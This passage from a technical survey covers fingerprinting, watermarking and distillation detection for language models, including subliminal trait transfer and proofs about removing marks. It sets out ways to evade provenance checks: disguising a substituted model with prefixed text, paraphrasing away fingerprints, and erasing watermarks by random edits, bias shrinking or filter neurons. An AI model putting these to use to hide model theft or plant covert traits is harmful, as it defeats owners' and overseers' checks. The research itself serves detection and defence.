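Layout also helps to explain why a classifier trained on one language can recognise a model from text in another. A classifier trained on English answers identified the source of Chinese answers 39.0% of the time, without using the words themselves. Its accuracy was 35.0% when it used only length, layout, punctuation and repetition.

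Modarres and colleagues also compared versions of the same base model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and then applied between 5% and 100% of the learned change. Averaged over these strengths, they could tell an adapted model's answers from the original's 58 to 60% of the time for Llama and 68 to 70% for Qwen, depending on the kind of clue they used. Guessing would give 50%. Neighbouring strengths were much harder to tell apart, with accuracy of about 51 to 53% for Llama and 55 to 57% for Qwen. They tested only unaltered answers from these versions, so it isn't known how much of the difference would survive paraphrasing.

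An accuracy of 60% on single answers is weak, but a majority vote over 100 answers would be right about 97% of the time if the errors were independent. Light fine-tuning therefore changes a model's writing enough to detect with many answers. The adapted model may still resemble its parent. To test that, the researchers would have had to include unrelated models among the classifier's options.

### A style that changes with the conversation

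Tian found that a model's style can change considerably without any training. The experiments simulate a dishonest reseller who answers the first four turns of a conversation with the model the customer pays for and the later turns with a cheaper one. The substitute receives the whole conversation, including the first model's replies.

At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, a classifier detected DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as an impostor for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 97% of cases when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but in only 72% when it had taken over the conversation from Sonnet. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from Sonnet's developer, detection fell from 87% to 54%. The size of the drop depends on the pair of models. When DeepSeek took over from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, detection fell only from 98% to 92%.

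Across ten pairs, the handover raised the classifier's log-odds for the first model by 6.5, multiplying the odds by nearly 700. To find the cause, Tian changed the earlier replies but kept the user's next request the same. Having another model restate those replies removed 2.7 to 4.3 of the 6.5. Rewriting the same content in a third model's style made the substitute write more like that third model, multiplying the classifier's odds for it by about seven. Only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences appeared in the earlier conversation, so the substitute was not simply repeating text.

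Training can also give a model another model's style, but these experiments changed no weights. The classifier measured the combined effect of the weights and the preceding text, so someone hosting a stolen model could shift its style by placing suitable text before each question. This would hide the fingerprint without erasing it.

How well this would hide a model depends on the examiner's test. Questions such as "flip a coin" still exposed every substitute after the handover. Tian's LINEUP test sends the same conversation to the genuine model several times and checks whether the suspect reply stands out. After four replies, it detected 81% of substitutes, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. A variant that compares numerical representations of the texts detected all of them.

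### Whether the answers stay as good

None of these rewriting experiments measured the quality of the answers a thief would end up with. Sun, Modarres and their colleagues tracked recognition but did not score the rewritten answers for accuracy or usefulness. Tian had two people check paraphrases of the earlier replies, and they judged that between 6% and 18% had lost important content. Tian did not grade the substitute models' own replies, but cites other studies in which taking over another model's conversation changed performance on the task.

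Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025), in *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, come closest to measuring both the fingerprint and capabilities. They report that when a second model reworded the output of nine small models, correct identification fell from nearly 100% to 24%, while the reworded text scored 0.956 for similarity in meaning to the original. However, a similarity score can miss a changed number or a dropped "not", either of which can make an answer wrong.

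In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) did measure quality. They looked for phrases that a model uses far more often than people do. In stories by Google's Gemma-3-12B, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human text. Their software detects such phrases as the model writes, goes back to the first token of each and picks a plausible alternative. It saves these choices as training examples. Fine-tuning then lowers the logit of the unwanted token and raises those of the alternatives, with a penalty for changing any other logit.

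This removed 83 to 92% of the listed phrases. Writing quality, as rated by GPT-5, stayed within 1% of the original, and scores in mathematics and general knowledge stayed within 1 to 3%. A standard training method applied to the same examples removed 80 to 82% of the phrases and lowered writing quality by 6 to 15 points.

So a developer can change some of a model's most conspicuous wording with little loss of capability, if the method is gentle enough. Paech and colleagues did not test whether a classifier still recognised the model afterwards. It might well, because the shuffling experiment suggests that much of what identifies a model is in its ordinary words. McGovern and colleagues tried to remove the fingerprint with reinforcement learning, but their results were inconclusive.

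### What a model chooses to say

Two studies of longer texts suggest that a model's fingerprint extends beyond wording and layout, so even a good rewriter might not be able to remove all of it without changing the content.

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) had five models write stories from 10,272 prompts based on published human stories. Another model then answered questions about each story, such as how often the plot jumps in time and whether the hero's choices decide the ending. Using only the answers about narrative, a classifier identified whether a human or one of the five models, and which one, had written each story, with an average F1 score of 68.4%. Adding questions about style raised the score to 77.3%. In Claude's stories, for example, events escalated little, while GPT's often used gossip to move the plot. The model answering the questions read the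 full stories, so the stories' wording may have influenced some of its answers.

In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided most of that problem by training a detector on paraphrased outlines. They also asked people to write 50 stories in their own words from outlines of AI-generated stories. Their detector traced the ideas to AI in 68% of these stories, while Pangram 4, a commercial detector that relies on wording, flagged 8%. The test distinguishes AI ideas from human ones and doesn't identify individual models, but it shows that a complete rewrite can leave evidence of the content's origin.

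A model's choice of content can identify it without reflecting how well it writes. Many plots are equally good, so a model that stopped using gossip as a plot device would not necessarily write worse stories. Results from Modarres and colleagues support this distinction. A classifier trained on other sets of prompts identified models with 95.3% accuracy for arguments and advice, 87.8% for creative writing and 84.7% for explanations. Accuracy fell to 39.4% for combining supplied notes and 35.9% for rewriting a supplied passage, tasks that also take skill but leave fewer choices open. Much of the fingerprint therefore seems to come from choices between acceptable answers, which a thief could in principle change without making the answers worse.

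The traits that Desai and colleagues list for each developer's models show which changes to the text would affect its quality. They took the traits from the recognising models' explanations of their verdicts, but those explanations may not reflect what the verdicts depended on. GPT models leave out the comma before "and" in lists, and Claude puts spaces around its dashes. A thief could change both without making the model worse. Gemini invents sources and quotations in news articles, so removing that trait would improve it.

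Claude's opinion pieces, on the other hand, contain a lot of accurate real-world detail. Removing this recognisable trait would make a stolen model less informative, so a sensible thief would keep it and change the punctuation, stock phrases and layout first. None of these studies tested whether those changes would stop a classifier retrained on the altered model's answers from identifying the model.

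## Whether a student model inherits its teacher's fingerprint

Distillation is a natural test of how closely a fingerprint and a skill are linked, because the student receives only outputs from the teacher. If the student learns the skill without picking up the fingerprint, the two can be separated.

### What stays in the teacher's weights

A student that starts from its own random weights doesn't inherit fingerprints in the teacher's weights. Training makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's but doesn't pull the student's weights towards the teacher's, so the two models count as independent under Zhu and colleagues' exact test. A search for traces of the starting weights would find the student's own seed.

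Many student models start from a public model. Comparing weights then identifies that public model and reveals nothing about the teacher. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training a Qwen model on answers from its much larger model R1. The student's weights should match Qwen's, even though it learned its reasoning from R1.

A student doesn't inherit the ellipse in its teacher's logits either, although the ellipse is a fingerprint of the outputs. The student has its own final layer and therefore its own ellipse. Even a student trained directly on the teacher's logits doesn't match them closely enough for its own logits to lie on the teacher's ellipse.

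A student usually doesn't inherit planted triggers because it never sees them in training, as in the toy network with the secret input. Entangled marks in image classifiers did transfer to many copies, at rates that varied widely between experiments. The remaining candidate for an inherited fingerprint is the teacher's behaviour on ordinary questions, which is what the student trains on.

### How a text watermark reaches the student

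In the text watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the secret key doesn't change, so the same preceding tokens always lead to the same favoured half of the vocabulary. Suppose that after "a very" the favoured half contains "large" but not "big". The teacher's marked answers then contain "a very large" more often than they otherwise would, and a student trained on them learns to prefer "large" after "a very". The student picks up many small preferences like this one without learning the key, and the owner can use the key to check whether they match the favoured halves.

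Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, describe earlier work that found a diluted version of the watermark in students trained on marked text. They turn this into a formal test. The owner gives the student n passages, each ending in a different pair of tokens, and calculates g, the average probability that the student's next token is in the favoured half. A student that never saw marked text should have a g of about 0.5, because the key is random. The probability of a g this high by chance is at most

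p = exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

With 10,000 passages, a g of 0.52 gives p = e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003, which is strong evidence. A g of 0.51 gives p = e⁻² ≈ 0.14, so the owner would need 40,000 passages to get equally strong evidence. If the student is only available through an interface, the owner can sample one token per passage and count how many are favoured.

An owner can make the inherited bias stronger by marking the teacher's answers more heavily, but this also makes the answers worse.

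### Choosing the words that a student will learn from

Antidistillation Fingerprinting, which Xu and colleagues introduced in February 2026, is designed to make a student inherit more bias for the same loss of quality. It raises a token's score according to how much a student would change after training on that token, whereas the ordinary watermark raises every favoured token's score by the same amount.

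The owner doesn't have the student, so a small public model serves as a proxy. Let q_t be the proxy's probability for token t, and L the total probability it gives to the favoured half. A training step on token t changes the proxy's weights in the direction that makes t more likely. Whether this also raises L depends on how well that direction agrees with the direction that raises L:

Δ_t = ⟨∇ log q_t, ∇L⟩

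Calculating this separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. Xu and colleagues simplify it by assuming that training can change each logit equally easily and without affecting the others. This is exactly true only if the final layer is the only part that trains. The formula then becomes

Δ_t = q_t × (1 − L) for a favoured token, and Δ_t = −q_t × L for any other

The software adds λ × Δ_t to the teacher's logit, where λ sets the strength of the mark. This takes one extra run of the proxy per token.

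An example shows why this does less damage. Suppose a calculation has reached a step where only two tokens are possible, the right number and a wrong one, and only the wrong one is in the favoured half. Both the teacher and the proxy give the right number 99% and the wrong number 1%. An ordinary watermark that adds 5 to the favoured logit raises the wrong number's probability to 60%, while the new method, with λ = 64, raises it to about 3.5%. If the two tokens start at 50% each, both methods pick the favoured one more than 99% of the time. Using the proxy's probabilities therefore concentrates the bias where the teacher finds more than one token plausible.

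### Detection in mathematics, dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues tested both kinds of mark on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), open-ended conversations (OASST1) and short programming tasks (MBPP). For mathematics and dialogue, the teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B. The student was either the same model as the proxy or Llama-3.2-3B. Using Llama tests whether the method works when the owner guesses the student's design wrong. The code experiments used similar models suited to programming or following instructions.

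The new method gave stronger evidence than the ordinary watermark in all three subjects when answer quality was the same. In one mathematics comparison at equal accuracy, the new method had a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary watermark.

The researchers also trained 100 students on marked mathematics answers and 100 on unmarked ones to measure how often the owner would catch a copy. In the most realistic case, the owner could only query the student, had guessed its design wrongly and didn't have its training data. In that case, the new method detected 55% of the marked students without a false alarm among the unmarked ones, compared with 24% for the ordinary watermark.

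The mark made the teacher less accurate. At the strength used in this test, the teacher solved 67% of the mathematics problems, compared with about 80% at the weakest setting for which the paper gives examples. The owner therefore lost at least 13 points of accuracy, and the test still missed nearly half the copies. At the strongest setting illustrated, the teacher solved only about 40%, and some answers became repetitive.

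The mark harmed the students' performance less than the teacher's. When the student was the same model as the proxy, even a strong mark barely lowered its accuracy on new mathematics problems. So a student can acquire both the skill and the mark, although the marked teacher gives its customers noticeably worse answers.

An owner who doesn't want to make every user's answers worse could mark only those sent to suspicious accounts. The student's training data would then contain both marked and unmarked answers. Xu and colleagues simulated this with mathematics answers, using marks strong enough to reduce the teacher's accuracy to about 50%. The evidence weakened as the marked share fell. The new method outperformed the ordinary watermark for most mixtures, but neither worked well when the marked share was very small. The evidence would be much stronger if the owner somehow obtained the student's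 training data and tested the student on those exact texts.

### Whether a student can lose an inherited watermark

Mixing other data with the marked answers can therefore weaken the mark, although the experiment didn't measure how much skill a student would gain from each mixture. Xu and colleagues also varied how the student trained, including training all its weights and storing the base model at lower precision. Their mark remained stronger than the ordinary watermark each time. They didn't try to remove either mark from a finished student, so we don't know how much skill the student would lose in the process.

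The way the mark works suggests two attacks. Someone building a student could have another model reword the teacher's answers before training, which would break up many of the word sequences that carry the bias but might introduce errors. They could also train the finished student further on unmarked text about the same subject, which might weaken the mark without harming the skill.

Students trained on logits may be easier to identify than students trained on text. *How To Catch a Distilled Model* planted a mark in a teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, that depends on the teacher's internal activity. It selected neurons active on 1% to 50% of tokens and used a secret key to assign each neuron small increases or decreases in the probabilities of 256 random tokens. It then trained the teacher to apply these changes whenever the neuron was active, with a penalty for altering its other predictions.

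A smaller Qwen model trained on the marked teacher's token probabilities passed the detection test, which compares the student's match to the real key with its match to 1,000 random keys. A student trained only on the teacher's text scored 2.3 standard deviations above the random keys, or 1.8 after a correction for the unmarked teacher's tendencies, and both scores were below the researchers' threshold. This fits the difference in training data, since the full probabilities include every small increase and decrease, while text shows only the chosen token at each step.

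### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can inherit a trait from its teacher without anyone deliberately giving the student that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025, naming it subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their study in 2026. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main experiment. Cloud's team told a language model that it loved owls in its system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. They had it continue lists of numbers, filtered out anything that referred to the trait, and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the lists. The second copy then showed a preference for owls too.

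This student acquired the teacher's trait without becoming better at any useful task. It learned the trait from data that seemed unrelated to owls, and a person checking the data would have had no reason to reject it.

A second experiment uses MNIST's handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits, plus three auxiliary outputs that don't correspond to any digit. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the first ten outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on images of random noise, which contain no digits.

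Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this with 100 different seeds. The students averaged 55% accuracy at reading digits, compared with 10% for guessing. Here, the students learned the skill itself from outputs that seemed unrelated to it. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) points out that the two sets of outputs have separate final weights and are connected only through the layers they share. To match the meaningless outputs, the student has to change those shared layers, which also affects how it reads digits.

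### Why shared starting weights help

The argument for this effect compares the direction the teacher moved during training with the direction the student moves when it imitates the teacher. Suppose both start from the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. For a given input, let J be the table of how much each output changes per unit change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's initial outputs by about Jδ.

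The student takes a step to reduce this difference. With a squared error and a learning rate of η, the step is ηJᵀJδ. Multiplying it by the teacher's own change gives

δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves in a direction opposed to the teacher's, whatever the input is and whatever the outputs mean.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and one meaningless output with J = (1, 2). If training moved the teacher by δ = (0.3, 0.1), its output changed by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. With η = 0.1, the student moves by 0.1 × 0.5 × (1, 2) = (0.05, 0.1). The dot product of the two moves is 0.015 + 0.01 = 0.025, which is positive, so the student moves partly, but only partly, in the teacher's direction. If the teacher's move made it better at reading digits, a small enough student move should make the student better at it too.

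If the student starts from different weights, its J is different too, so the two factors no longer combine into a square and their product could be positive or negative. Even with shared starting weights, the argument covers only one small training step, and real training takes many.

Kitkana and Arora therefore compared, over a whole training run, the direction in which imitation pushed the student with the direction that would have improved its digit reading. The two agreed slightly on 78% of steps, and the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. They then repeated the training and, whenever the two directions agreed, removed the part of the student's step that would have improved its digit reading. Accuracy fell to 10% while the student matched the meaningless outputs as closely as before, which shows that the very small but persistent agreement had produced the skill.

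### The dispute over language models

It is less clear whether the same explanation holds for language models. Blank and colleagues found that the instruction to prefer an animal acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's hidden vectors. When they removed this direction while the teacher was writing its numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. A student trained on the unaltered numbers developed a similar direction, and reversing that change removed over half of the preference.

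They argue that this is why the trait rarely passes between different models, which represent the same concept with different directions. They found the effect only when they trained a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) using an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that whether a student picked up its teacher's preference depended on the adapter's rank, which limits how many independent directions of change the adapter can add. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about preferences. After training on numbers generated by a teacher that preferred wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter.

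Whether the trait appeared also depended on the system prompt. When the prompt named the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing, a student with a rank-8 adapter mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers. Tested with Qwen's usual prompt, the same student mentioned them in 0.9%. An examiner who used only Qwen's usual prompt would have missed the trait.

Two later results contradict the claim that adapters are necessary. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (Feng, 2026) reports the effect with every adapter rank tested and with full training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) reports it with full training and the simplest kind of optimiser.

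Tang and colleagues also tested teachers and students that did not share starting weights. They used families of small models whose developers had varied the seed, the order of the training data or the data itself. The released models labelled as having different starting weights actually shared them, so the researchers had to train new ones to isolate the effect of the seed.

They trained students with many settings and counted how often a student preferred the target animal more strongly than any comparable student trained on neutral numbers did. The table gives some of their results for number lists.

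| Teacher and student | Runs above every neutral student | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

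All these shares were far above chance. So transfer doesn't require shared starting weights, though they made it much stronger among the Pythia models. Among the OLMo models, they made little difference once the data also varied. The gradient argument is compatible with both results, since it shows that shared weights are enough for some transfer but doesn't rule out other causes.

One such route is how often the teacher writes each number. Tang and colleagues counted the first numbers in the teacher's answers, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. Between copies of the same Pythia model, these lists still passed on 40 to 92% of the preference. For OLMo, they passed on only 5 to 36%, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must matter more for that model.

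When students trained on the teacher's token probabilities, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Some of the transfer was direct, because the teacher gave words for bears a higher probability even in unrelated text, and the student could learn from that. In a test that used only the teacher's ten or so most likely tokens, almost none of the preference passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one after the researchers excluded animal names.

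Most of these models were small, and the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student became worse at predicting ordinary text. An accidental preference would therefore be a poor way to prove distillation between two unrelated commercial models. It might work better if the owner knew that the student and teacher had started from the same base model.

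### Acquiring the skill without the trait

In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student could learn a useful skill from a teacher without also picking up the teacher's hidden preference. They told each teacher to love a certain animal, had it write solutions to GSM8K problems, and kept only the correct solutions that didn't mention the animal. The student could learn both mathematics and the preference from this text.

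Liminal training penalises the student for moving away from its original predictions. The penalty is strongest during the first pass through the data and then fades to zero. Whoever trains the student doesn't need to know which trait the teacher has.

Averaged over five models, ordinary training raised the probability of naming the animal by 3.3 points and accuracy on GSM8K by 23.0 points. Liminal training raised them by 0.9 and 22.2 points. The results in mathematics differed greatly between models, though. Llama-3-8B improved by 7.3 points less with liminal training than with ordinary training, while three of the other models did slightly better with liminal training.

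In another experiment, the teacher wrote its solutions in French. Liminal training let the student learn from them while still answering English questions in English, and the student kept much of its improvement in mathematics. So the student could learn from the training examples without adopting even a conspicuous feature that they all shared.

Liminal training did not work in the digit experiment. When Kitkana and Arora applied it, the student's accuracy fell only from 55% to 49%. The penalty slowed the transfer at first, but the student caught up as the penalty faded. None of these studies tested liminal training against a text watermark, which might be harder to keep out of the student because it consists of thousands of separate preferences.

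### Students that claim another developer's name

Some traits pass to a student model through associations it already has. In 2026, researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from models including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They removed every example that named a model or laboratory, fine-tuned other models on the rest, and asked those models who had made them.

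OLMo-3-32B, a base model with no training as an assistant, claimed to be Claude in 2.8% of its answers after training on human-written replies and in 52.8% after training on Claude Sonnet 4's replies. Claims to be GPT rose from 45.5% with human-written replies to 70.5% with GPT-4o's. Replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and the newer GPT-5.5 had little effect.

The researchers suggest that the student recognises the style from its original training data, which contains many AI-written texts and discussions of chatbots. OLMo-3's data mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times. This would explain why the students usually named models that were older and more widely discussed than their actual teachers. It also means that the name a student gives itself is poor evidence of distillation. OLMo called itself GPT in nearly half its answers after further training on only human replies.

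To test whether style was responsible, the researchers had another model rewrite Claude's answers in crude "caveman" English without formatting. This removed almost all of the effect in two of the three students. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept 28 points of its original 66-point increase, so it must have picked up something besides the most obvious features of the wording.

A student model can adopt its teacher's name without adopting all of its views. A large Qwen model trained on Claude's replies called itself Claude in 40.3% of answers. On politically sensitive questions about China, however, it still gave many answers that followed the Chinese government's position, while Claude gave almost none. Each student was trained only once, so small differences between teachers may be due to chance.

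A follow-up experiment tested whether students claim to be the model that wrote their training answers or the model whose style those answers imitate. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered questions while imitating one of the others, given either its name or three examples of its writing. Across 36 student training runs, students claimed to be the model that wrote the answers 17.7 points more often than students trained on human replies did. Imitation increased claims to be the imitated model by 0.3 points, which is not a detectable change.

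The students' writing moved towards the imitated model. A style classifier's average score for that model rose by 13.7 points in the teachers' answers and by 10.6 points in the students', but the classifier still scored the original writer higher for 35 of the 36 students. The imitations may have been too weak to change the students' identity claims, so the experiment doesn't prove that students inherit identity and style separately. DeepSeek was again a partial exception, because its claims shifted towards Claude when Gemini imitated Claude.

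A student model's style is more useful evidence of which teacher it learned from than its own claims are. In controlled experiments where a student learned from one teacher, a detector identified the right teacher almost every time, even with little information about how the student was trained.

### Censorship that did not carry over

Companies that distil Chinese models have a practical reason to ask whether their students also inherit censorship. The American company CTGT trained a student on outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refuses some politically sensitive questions or answers them in ways that favour the Chinese government. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the student did not inherit this censorship. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, a DeepSeek model replied that there was no evidence for them, while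 the student replied that the evidence showed they existed.

CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. Models from four other laboratories judged the answers. CTGT had designed the student for financial reasoning, and Albergotti reports that its distilled models did well on financial benchmarks, though not as well as the largest open models.

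OpenAI's GPT-OSS acquired a skill from DeepSeek without its censorship, but this was an easy case. According to CTGT's own announcement, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, the training data contained no politically sensitive material about China. The two models also didn't share starting weights, so the strongest known route for subliminal learning was missing. A student trained on DeepSeek's answers to political questions might well learn to censor. CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship didn't transfer.

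What a student inherits seems to depend mostly on what the training answers contain. Useful answers can contain a text watermark and the teacher's writing style, so a student can pick these up along with the skill. Students also picked up animal preferences from lists of numbers that taught no useful skill, and the digit students learned a skill from meaningless outputs. Students did not inherit the teacher's weights, its ellipse, most of its triggers, or political positions that the answers never expressed. An owner who suspects distillation therefore has to look for evidence in the student's ordinary answers. A careful developer has the best chance of altering that evidence by changing the training answers before training begins.

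## What can be proved about removing a mark

An experiment can show whether one attack removed a mark, but only a proof can show that some attack must succeed or that every attack must damage the model. Researchers have proved theorems of both kinds, and these are consistent because they rest on different assumptions about what the attacker knows.

### Why an eraser exists for text watermarks

*Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks* (Sato, Takezawa and colleagues, 2023) begins with a mark that replaces every ordinary space in a text with a space character that looks the same but has a different code. A program can detect the substitute immediately, but anyone who knows about it can restore the ordinary spaces without making the text worse.

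They then prove that more elaborate watermarks share this weakness. The proof treats texts as points, with a small distance between texts of similar meaning, and uses a loss to measure how badly a text answers its prompt. It has four assumptions:

- Texts that are close together have similar losses. At a distance of 0.1, the losses differ by at most 0.1.
- Marking raises the average loss by at most a.
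- On average, the marked text is within distance b of the text the model would have written without the mark.
- The detector never flags unmarked text.

The eraser replaces a marked text with the nearest text the unmarked model could have written, and it doesn't need the owner's key to do this. The detector never flags such a text, so the mark is gone. The model's own unmarked answer is one of the candidates, so the nearest candidate is at most b away on average, and switching to it adds at most b to the loss. Marking adds at most a, so the erased text is at most a + b worse on average than the unmarked answer. If a is 0.01 and b is 0.05, that is at most 0.06.

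The fourth assumption is too strict for most language models. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so an unmarked model could write any text, including one full of favoured words. A detector that never flags text an unmarked model could write would therefore never flag anything. Sato and colleagues prove a second version that allows a small false-alarm rate. Its eraser swaps each marked text for a random unmarked one, with probabilities chosen so that the results have the same distribution as unmarked text, and the detector flags them only at its false-alarm rate. This eraser has to know how often the marked model produces each text.

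Neither proof provides a practical way to find the replacement. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible texts of 200 tokens, too many to search. The first eraser also requires the set of texts the unmarked model could write, and someone who has the unmarked model doesn't need an eraser. Sato and colleagues suggest translating the text into French and back as an approximation that takes little compute, but they don't measure how well it works.

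The third assumption can fail too. Suppose one answer suits only question 1, another suits only question 2, and a third suits both. The unmarked model gives the specific answers, while the marked model always gives the third. An eraser given only the answer can't determine which specific answer to replace it with, although the host of a stolen model, who also sees the question, could. Sato and colleagues conclude that a durable mark is more plausible for essays, which can take many good forms, than for translations, but they consider the assumption realistic for most existing watermarks. In a long story, though, one different word early on can change the rest of the plot, so b may be large.

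*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) turns the existence proof into a procedure. The attacker needs one program that makes small random edits and another that judges quality. The attacker edits the marked text repeatedly, rejecting any edit that makes it worse than it was at the start. After enough edits, the text is almost independent of the original, so the detector flags it about as rarely as unmarked text. According to *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), the proof requires that small edits can lead from any good text to any other without passing through a bad one. The attacker's chances also depend on how good the result must be. If it must reach median quality, the probability of success is only about half the maximum.

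These theorems are about texts, so a host who ran such an eraser on every reply would keep a mark from showing but leave it in the model's weights.

### A secret direction in the weights

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) proves a result in the other direction, for a mark stored in the weights. The model has one output bias per token, a number it adds to that token's logit whatever the text. To mark the model, the owner adds a random amount to each bias, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and keeps the list of amounts, Δ, as the key.

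A model's biases can be pictured as a point with one coordinate per token. The original is at w and the marked model at w + Δ. For a suspect model at z, the examiner calculates

score = (z − w) · Δ

The original model scores 0 and the marked model scores about nσ², where n is the number of tokens. If the examiner declares a match when the score is above half that value, the detection boundary is a flat surface halfway between the two models, perpendicular to the line joining them.

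Someone who knows Δ can move the model straight across the boundary. Christ and colleagues assume that the remover doesn't know it. After seeing the marked model, the remover's beliefs about where the original lies follow a normal distribution centred on the marked model, with no direction more likely than any other. In the theorem, lost quality is measured by distance from the original.

With n = 10,000 and σ = 1, the mark Δ has a length of about √10,000 = 100, the marked model scores about 10,000, and the threshold is 5,000. A remover who knows the direction has to move the model by only 50, because that lowers the score by 50 × 100 = 5,000. A remover who picks a direction blindly and moves the model by 50 typically changes the score by about 50, and is as likely to raise it as to lower it. The blind remover has to move the model by 5,000 for a typical change to be 5,000. The model is then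 50 times as far from the original as the marked model was, so by this measure its quality is very poor.

In general, removing the mark blindly takes a change nearly √n times as large as adding it did. Christ and colleagues concede that no watermark can stop a remover who knows enough to train an unmarked model. Earlier guarantees had similar limits. Adi and colleagues assumed that nobody could produce an accurate model in much less time than training takes. The guarantee in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* holds only while the weights stay within a set distance of their marked values.

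The owner can also look for the mark in a text by adding up Δ for each distinct token it contains. The proof for this test covers removers who change only the output biases, and it requires varied text. At σ = 0.3, the guarantee means little for texts with fewer than about 125 distinct tokens, and most responses in the experiments had fewer than 100.

Christ and colleagues tested the mark on OPT-6.7B by adding more random noise to the biases. With noise as strong as the mark, the detector still found the mark in over 80% of texts when σ was at least 0.6. With noise twice as strong and σ = 1, the quality score fell to 0 out of 100, compared with 59.9 for unmarked text, and the detector found the mark in at least half of texts. These results agree with the theorem, but random noise is the kind of blind attack the theorem assumes.

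### What a remover may know

Distance from the original is a poor measure of quality. In the example, a thief could add 51 to every bias. This would move the model by 51 × 100 = 5,100 but leave every output the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. To avoid false alarms, the test on the weights also treats any model more than 5,000 from the marked one as unmarked, so it would miss the stolen model. The owner can prevent this by subtracting the average bias before comparing. The thief's change doesn't affect the test on text.

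The assumption about the remover's knowledge matters more. Suppose the remover knows that the original biases were scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the mark. Adding the mark made the biases too large on the whole, so the remover shrinks each one to 40% of its value. The score falls from about 10,000 to about 4,000, which is below the threshold, so the remover has erased the mark. The distance from the original also falls, from 100 to about 72, so the model has improved by the theorem's measure.

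Most people who try to remove a mark in practice know even more. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that no prominent open model has bias terms in its output layer. The owner has to add them to carry the mark, and anyone who downloads the model can switch them off, which restores the original exactly.

A remover can also learn about the mark from ordinary text. A bias of +0.8 multiplies a token's odds by about 2.2, so the remover can look for it by comparing how often the marked model uses each word with how often people do. Fine-tuning on human text corrects the bias automatically, because it lowers the probability of words the model overuses.

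### Why triggers have to look ordinary

In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) treats removing a trigger mark as the problem of deciding whether some network of at most s neurons agrees with the original on every ordinary input but answers at least one trigger differently. If the weights have limited precision, this problem is in the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some object exists that passes a test for every possible input. Wurm suspects that the problem is among the hardest in the class but doesn't prove it.

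As Wurm notes, a program that compares two networks can show that one attempt to remove a mark failed, but not that every other attempt would fail.

When s allows a few extra neurons, the mark can always be removed. Wurm describes the ordinary inputs by a list of linear inequalities and places the triggers outside them, so every trigger breaks at least one inequality. For example, if ordinary inputs satisfy x₁ ≤ 1 and a trigger has x₁ = 3, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − 1) gives 0 for every ordinary input and 2 for the trigger. Adding a multiple of it to the output spoils the secret answer without changing the output for any ordinary input. A thief can add such a neuron for every inequality without knowing any of the triggers.

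In practice, this is a filter that gives wrong answers to unusual inputs, similar to the filters that defeated several trigger schemes for language models. It would miss triggers that look like ordinary inputs.

### A watermark, a defence or a transferable attack

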